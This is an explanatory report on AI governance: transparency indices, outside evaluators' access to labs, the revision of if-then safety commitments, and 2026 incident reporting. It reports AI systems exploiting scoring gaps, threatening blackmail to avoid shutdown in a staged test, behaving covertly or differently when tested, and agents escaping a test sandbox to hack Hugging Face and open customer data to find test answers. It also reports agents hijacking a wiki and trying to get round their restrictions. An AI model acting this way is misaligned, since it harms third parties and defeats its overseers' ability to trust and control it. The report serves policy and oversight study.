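The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their policies on misuse. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that 13 companies averaged about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

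Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Only nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the rest became stricter. Fewer companies also prepared their own reports, and those that do tend to score higher. All 14 companies in the 2024 index filed their own, but only seven of the 23 that the researchers contacted in 2025 did so. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public information. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure, however. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training.

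The total score is also a poor measure of disclosure about danger, since many questions concern data, labour or market share. Most companies publish some tests of their models' capabilities and risks. But Wan and colleagues found that outsiders often could not reproduce them, and that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may appear more capable than it is, so this gap affects the results experts would use to settle their disagreements.

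The index cannot yet show whether mandates work. The researchers assessed the models that companies regarded as their flagships in May 2025, before the EU's duties began and California passed SB 53. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The scores will be most useful as a baseline, if later editions keep enough questions the same.

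### Lessons for AI transparency laws

Readers need to be able to compare what companies disclose. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group that commented on the draft of the California Report, pointed out that developers use different methods to assess the same risk. It also argued that a label such as "low" or "medium" is little use unless the company gives enough detail for independent experts to repeat the test. A law could require companies to report certain details of any test, such as the model version, method, number of attempts and error rate, without prescribing the tests themselves.

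Keeping disclosures available is an easier problem. SB 53 and Local Law 144 both have companies publish documents on their own websites. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers also send audits to a public repository and that old versions stay available. Doing the same for AI frameworks would let anyone see when a company weakened a promise.

Independent checks help only if the checker has a reason to be honest. The best evidence is a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%. The experiment moved some plants, chosen at random, to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their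 readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

Illinois has adopted only some of these protections. Its auditors must be financially independent of the developer, but the developer still hires them. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, especially when there are few possible clients. A state that assigned the auditors and repeated a sample of their work would have more reason to trust the results.

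Disclosure also works only if its users can act on it. Diners can choose another restaurant and investors can sell shares in a dangerous mine, but businesses that buy AI models have little reason to respond to dangers that fall on other people. Officials have a stronger reason to respond. The EU's AI Office can order changes to a model, but California's emergency office cannot, so in California the chain of responses that Fung and colleagues describe depends on the legislature passing another law.

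Finally, the penalty for withholding information has to outweigh the harm a company expects from disclosing it. The clinical-trial sponsors could have been fined heavily but were not, and some employers in New York risked more by publishing an audit than by withholding one. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation may be too small to matter to a company that expects a damaging report to delay a major release. CDT also warns of "transparency-washing", in which companies make token disclosures that do them no harm and use up the political attention available for stronger measures. A fine for missing documents would not prevent this, because the company would have filed everything the law required.

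## What outside evaluators can test and what they found

A company that writes its own disclosures also chooses the tests behind them, so people who distrust the company have little reason to accept its results. An outside evaluator can choose different tests and publish an unwelcome result, but what that result can show depends on what the company lets the evaluator see. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argued in a framework with 47 co-authors that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information.

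### What each level of access can answer

| Access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of a released model | How does the product behave? | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Models with safeguards removed or weakened | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | How well the safeguards work, and how often anyone would try to defeat them |
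| Internal documents | Does the company's evidence support its conclusions? | Whether the documents are complete |
| Internal records, unreleased models and staff | What is happening inside the company, and does its public account match? | What the findings imply for later systems |

Tests of released models are good for comparing companies. Gray Swan, a startup that says it funds its own public assessments, measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a comparison that no company's own report would have allowed.

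Testing a model without its safeguards shows what a determined attacker might get from it. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, versions of its models with some safeguards removed, along with internal policies and access to some models' intermediate reasoning. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. But OpenAI (2026) cautions that tests with lowered safeguards measure underlying capability, not how its public products ordinarily behave. In the same disclosure, it reported that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of two outside partners' tests, so this kind of access carries its own risks.

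Documents let an evaluator check a company's reasoning without running tests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes work at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

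### One question at three levels of access

METR has studied, at several levels of access, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The answer affects how long governments can safely spend gathering evidence, because faster research leaves less time between a warning and the next generation of models.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, through the kind of programming interface that customers use. The tests gave evidence about that model's abilities but little about the pace of work inside Anthropic.

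The third study went much further. Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

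thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that adding recent unreleased models, which required internal access, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump followed by ordinary progress. Interviews and staff polls were less useful as measurements. Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the models were improving only about twice as fast.

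METR could also compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report in August said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

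This is the best evidence from 2026 that access can narrow a dispute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The blogger thezvi wrote that the study led many readers to expect faster progress, and that some of METR's own staff had not expected the acceleration. That is one person's impression, and people who already follow METR's work do not represent sceptical scientists.

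Sceptics cannot check the work, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, publishing some of the evidence that would best settle the dispute would also increase the danger, so the public may have to trust the evaluator.

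### Two capability results and what they leave open

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a full attack on a simulated computer network, called a range. In April 2026 a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May the figure was 6 of 10. Even one success proves that the capability exists. The increase is weaker evidence, because if the true success rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

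METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure capability more generally. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR made three incompatible estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and called none of them robust. Someone who expects rapid progress could cite the highest, and a sceptic could cite the lowest. Publishing all three was more honest than choosing one, but it did not settle how capable the model was.

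A sound test can still fail to support the claim people draw from it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, ask what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. In their example, a high score on a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not that it reasons like a graduate in general. The range result likewise shows that a model could defeat one simulated network. Whether it could defeat a real bank's network depends on whether the bank's staff would notice the intruder and how quickly they would respond. Experts can accept the range result and still disagree about that.

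Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret than tests of capability. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options, as Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, took the result as proof that researchers can steer a model into behaviour that makes headlines. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said the aim had been to show people what the risk looks like. They agreed on what the model did but disagreed about what it implied for ordinary use. In July 2025 the UK institute itself criticised many such studies for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions.

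A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, reported in 2025 that a new training method had reduced covert misbehaviour by a factor of up to 30. The researchers warned that models' awareness of their situation could distort such results, according to *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*. An optimist can attribute the fall to better behaviour, while a pessimist can attribute it to better detection of tests. More results from the same test would not show which explanation is right. Records of how models behave in real work might help, but only someone with access inside the company can examine them.

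Outside testing settles narrow questions best. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's staff first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, then demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI and OpenAI already agreed that a successful attack would be a fault, but people who disagree about loss of control have no comparable agreement about what would count as proof.

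### Access by permission and access by law

The American and British governments have obtained most of this access by agreement. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes the first American agreements, from August 2024. Under them, the institute that later became CAISI would receive major new models before and after release. OpenAI calls its arrangements with CAISI and the UK institute voluntary, and METR's access is also voluntary.

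When a company cooperates with evaluators, its engineers can explain how its systems work and fix problems quickly. But a company can also refuse access, limit it, or grant it too late to affect a release. As a result, evaluators know most about the companies that chose to cooperate. The EU's AI Office can compel access and fine companies that refuse, and from 2028 Illinois will require developers to open their records to auditors.

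California has so far regulated the evaluators instead of compelling access. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the Legislature, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Each verification organization must report annually, starting no sooner than 12 months after the state designates it. If the agency takes until the deadline, the first of these annual reports would arrive in 2029.

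CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. LegiList's digest of the bill before its final amendments includes a conflict-of-interest rule for auditors who had been employed by the audited company in the previous 12 months, and protections for whistleblowers who work for auditors. Newsom has since ordered officials to implement both laws faster.

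Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an outside evaluator. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version that offered developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified. Legislators dropped that protection, which leaves injured people free to sue but removes the strongest incentive for a developer to seek certification.

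### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, is an example. The two groups initially had two days at OpenAI. They eventually got six over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

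METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so refusing fees evidently does not remove the pressure. It also depends on companies for computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. The investigators spent them on a model from the same family as the models that took part in the attack.

In November an expert panel that Newsom had convened recommended licensing verification organisations and revoking the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. It also suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies would no longer choose their own. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors supports this idea, although it changed other things besides who chose the auditor. Assignment would help an evaluator like METR only if the law also guaranteed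 access, because a company could otherwise accept the state's auditor and still decide what that auditor sees.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, executives of both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that called for outside evaluation but did not explain how it should work. More than 200 researchers, including Hinton, signed a letter saying that evaluators should, at minimum, control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation.

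Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In their letter, the evaluators had argued against such commercial ties.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need its approval to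 publish. McCandlish described METR's November study as separate from this programme, so it is not evidence of what embedded evaluators can achieve.

OpenAI announced its arrangements with four evaluators on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
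- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models through rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests, but may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These are useful projects, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the research teams' members and choose which staff they may speak to. Informal contact may also have become harder. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety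 gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

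## If-then commitments and what happened when conditions were met

AI companies began publishing safety commitments in 2023, before any law required them to. Many are if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both built models that met the conditions in their commitments, or came close enough that the companies could not rule it out, so their actions can be compared with their promises.

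### Why people who disagree can both sign

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A company or regulator names a dangerous capability in advance, lists the safeguards that capability would require, and accepts that release or development must wait if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky thought this could be an appealing compromise. People who expect the capability soon would expect important safeguards soon, while people who expect it much later or never would expect little beyond a requirement to run tests.

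Suppose the safeguards would cost 50 units. Someone who sees a 2% chance that the capability will appear in the next five years expects the promise to cost 1 unit, plus the cost of the tests. Someone who sees an 80% chance expects it to cost 40 units and thinks avoiding a catastrophe is worth that much. Both can sign without first persuading the other to change their forecast.

They do have to agree that the capability would justify the safeguards, and on how to tell when it has arrived. A sceptic who thinks a model's advice adds little to a textbook might reject the safeguards altogether. She might also worry about false alarms, because a cautious commitment takes effect before anyone is certain. In a false alarm, she would bear the full 50 units even though her forecast was right. Karnofsky conceded that the approach might never be cautious enough for people who think the danger is huge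 and imminent, since tests cannot completely rule out a capability.

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The condition is met if a model's advice could give someone a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. That person would probably have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer could then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that could not meet these requirements should not keep the model at all.

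By May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, promised to do the same. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

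Governments made a weaker promise. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when the publication asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, the government said the agreements "speak for themselves". It also cites a report that three of the four companies that had promised the previous year to give Britain early access to their models had not yet done so.

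### Five parts that can fail

| Part | What it settles | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Which capability calls for action | The wording is vague, or describes the wrong danger |
| Test | Whether a model has reached the threshold | The test is too easy to prove danger, or takes too long |
| Required safeguard | What the developer must do | Nobody knows how to do it, or one company cannot do it alone |
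| Decision-maker | Who judges the test and the safeguard | The judge loses money if the answer is yes |
| Power to amend | Who can change the terms, and when | The company rewrites them as its models approach the threshold |

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, pointed out that the companies' early thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation. For example, one of OpenAI's depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training. Most tests were also much easier than the task people feared. A model that can't answer biology exam questions probably can't guide an amateur through making a weapon, but a model that can answer them may not be able to either. Easy tests therefore stop being informative once models start to pass them.

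Karnofsky proposed preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a weapon. If the model succeeded, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous capability, because no practical test could show otherwise.

In their early frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic specified which safeguards each threshold required, while Google DeepMind left this to be decided case by case. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. They also propose amendments, which need the board's approval.

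### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

The clearest case of a commitment changing what a company did is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force let the company release or store a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. A model past a threshold needed stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the relevant threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and deploy them.

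*Activating ASL3 protections* reports that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards but applied them anyway. The company's policy required them unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold, so uncertainty led to more protection by default.

The safeguards included programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons information, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so stealing the very large files that hold a model's weights would take longer and the company would have more time to notice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing while its previous model did not need these measures. The threshold had therefore served one of its purposes, giving engineers a target before the capability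 arrived.

On May 14 Anthropic also narrowed the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the people its security had to stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It reasoned that a flaw in the safeguards would give far more people access to dangerous advice than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from the same month, presented the critics' view. Anthropic had published the change in its changelog, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before the standard first applied.

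### How the pledge to pause changed

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with promises that depend on what its competitors do. These promises mainly concern "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

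| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
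| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to stop if several companies are closely matched and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. People worried about a race would most want someone to stop in that situation. Anthropic later added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it did not commit to pausing.

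Anthropic's main reason for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while less careful ones continued, those companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it also argued that government action on AI safety had been slow and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models. For example, it cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the security needed against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

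Karnofsky defended the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might drop important ones if other developers did not make similar promises. His 2024 primer had also recommended such escape clauses, so the change was consistent with the framework as he had described it. But it undermined the bargain that made the framework attractive, because the worried side had accepted a delay in restrictions in return for firm action once the condition was met.

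Anthropic also reported that its thresholds had created less agreement about risk than it hoped. It had expected to use the crossing of a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

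This account comes from the company itself and supports its decision to change the policy. But the company admits a failure, and its account is consistent with the evidence from outside testing that people can accept a result and still dispute what it means. If-then commitments had let people postpone arguing about when a capability would arrive, but once models came close, they had to argue about whether it had arrived.

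### OpenAI and the Critical tier

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four tiers, from "low" to "critical". The Carnegie Endowment's primer quotes it as allowing OpenAI to release only models that scored "medium" or below and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Both limits applied to scores that took safeguards into account.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. On September 1 OpenAI declared Astra its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

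A restricted release did not necessarily break OpenAI's promises. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI could still release a model with critical capabilities if safeguards reduced its score to medium. The 2025 terms, if they still applied, required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical tier only until its safeguards met the standard for that tier. In both cases the outcome depended on how good the safeguards were, which OpenAI judged itself.

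The Critical label seems to have affected how OpenAI released Astra, though a company might restrict a powerful hacking tool anyway for commercial or legal reasons. The label also gave legislators a developer's public statement that its model had reached the top tier of the developer's own scale. But it did not lead to a long halt, which many readers of the 2023 framework would probably have expected at that tier.

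### Whether the thresholds move

Critics accuse companies of changing their thresholds as models approach them. This accusation is easiest to check at Anthropic, which publishes each version of its policy with a changelog, and harder at companies that disclose less.

The first version of Anthropic's policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought the capability, at the level first described, needed ASL-3 protection. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below.

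Anthropic also reported four lapses in following its own rules during the policy's first year, in an October 2024 review preserved in its public log of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of tests three days late, run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, run another set that was not designed to show a required safety margin, and changed some tests without updating the policy. It judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed safety margin, arguing that deadlines had led to rushed work and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably.

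The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been especially hard to define. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with one based on a model's ability to compress two years of past AI progress into one year. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July.

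Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the rate of progress would also cross the threshold if AI plausibly caused much of the increase and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. Anthropic also said that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

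METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic did not use quite the same baseline, and its range was too wide to show clearly whether progress had doubled. Even a clear doubling would not have required Anthropic to stop unless one of the conditions about competitors also applied. The firmest consequence of crossing the threshold is an outside review of Anthropic's risk report if the public version leaves out important information. Crossing it would therefore produce more evidence and, in some circumstances, a delay.

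Not every amendment weakened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously a model had to significantly help a capable team cause damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now it must be able to substitute for scarce world-leading specialists, probably a harder condition to meet, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

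The changelog supports the claim that the thresholds moved, but it cannot show why. Anthropic may have learned that its early definitions were poor, found them inconvenient, or both. A company could reduce suspicion about its motives by reporting, for a year or so after each change, whether its models would have crossed the old threshold as well as the new one.

### Commitments someone might have written years ago

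Some critics propose "retroactive" if-then commitments. They ask what conditions a careful person would have set in 2020, before anyone had got used to current models, and argue that companies should now act as if they had agreed to them. One suggested condition is that a model appears to deceive people or pretends to share their aims. The critics say that models have already met such conditions, or come close enough to warrant caution, and that companies should pause until they have put in place safeguards that safety researchers agree on.

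The proposal is right that people can get used to each new capability and keep moving the point at which they would worry. But nobody can check what a careful person would have written in 2020, and someone who already knows what models can do could easily choose conditions that the models meet. Early thresholds can also be wrong. Anthropic actually committed to its original threshold for self-copying, and later decided that the capability was less dangerous than it had assumed. A model that deceives someone in a staged test might also meet a loosely written condition without showing how it would behave in ordinary use.

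A bigger difficulty is that if work can resume only when researchers agree on safeguards, the pause lasts as long as they disagree. Someone who thinks the danger is extreme may accept that, but a sceptic would not have signed such a commitment in 2020, so it loses the advantage of being acceptable to both sides. It would be fairer to judge companies by the promises they actually wrote, including those from Seoul.

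### What legal force would add

SB 53 makes a developer's published framework enforceable, but only until the company revises it. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so California may not be able to enforce the promises in the company's better-known policy. The EU's Code of Practice has the same basic weakness because companies write most of their own risk tiers.

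A stronger law could bind every major developer at once, which would address Anthropic's main reason for weakening its pledge. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Karnofsky also wrote that governments should eventually hold developers to stricter rules than developers would set for themselves. In 2024 he thought it was too early to prescribe particular commitments, but he thought practices might be mature enough for formal standards, and then regulation, in about two years.

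By that timetable governments could be starting now, but a statute could not yet rely on the tests alone. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's definition of accelerated research in February 2026, it would have enacted wording that the company revised twice by July. A law could instead specify who decides and who must prove what, and let a regulator update the technical definitions. The developer would then need the regulator's agreement to change a threshold, much as governments under the Montreal Protocol needed a large majority to cancel the scheduled cut in CFCs.

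Disclosure laws could help even without such a limit. Anthropic has promised to match competitors' safeguards only if it has strong evidence that those competitors have contained the risk, and now it often has to guess. Detailed, verified reports from every developer could supply that evidence and bring the promise into effect. The reports would not help if a competitor's safeguards turned out to be weak, because Anthropic would then be free to continue under its policy.

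## What incident reporting brought to light in 2026

California and the European Union both had incident-reporting duties in force in 2026. That year, AI agents got into other organisations' systems in several cases. The public record usually shows whether a company, the victim, outside researchers, journalists or a state investigator revealed a case. The dates are less reliable, because many come from the companies themselves.

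### How the cases became public

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 9 and 13, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

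Hugging Face, the victim, also gave more detail than OpenAI at first. In late July it published a 23-page report, while OpenAI, which had contributed to the report, added seven bullet points to its own earlier statement, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that they had opened five customer datasets, apparently looking for answers to the test. OpenAI published a full account on August 26, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. By then Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had publicly called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study (post quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

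METR and Redwood Research published their independent investigation in late August. They had agreed to examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. Readers therefore learned little about when OpenAI could have stopped the agents, though they learned a lot about how the agents behaved.

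Apparently prompted by the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. It announced them on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so Anthropic may have taken three months to notice the earliest incident.

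Outside researchers uncovered the next two cases. Four of them found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had turned DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, into a message board between May 11 and July 2. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Some agents also tried to get around their restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site. Reuters linked OpenAI to the case on September 4, and the company confirmed the link the next day. OpenAI's leaders had known about the case for weeks, according to earlier Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

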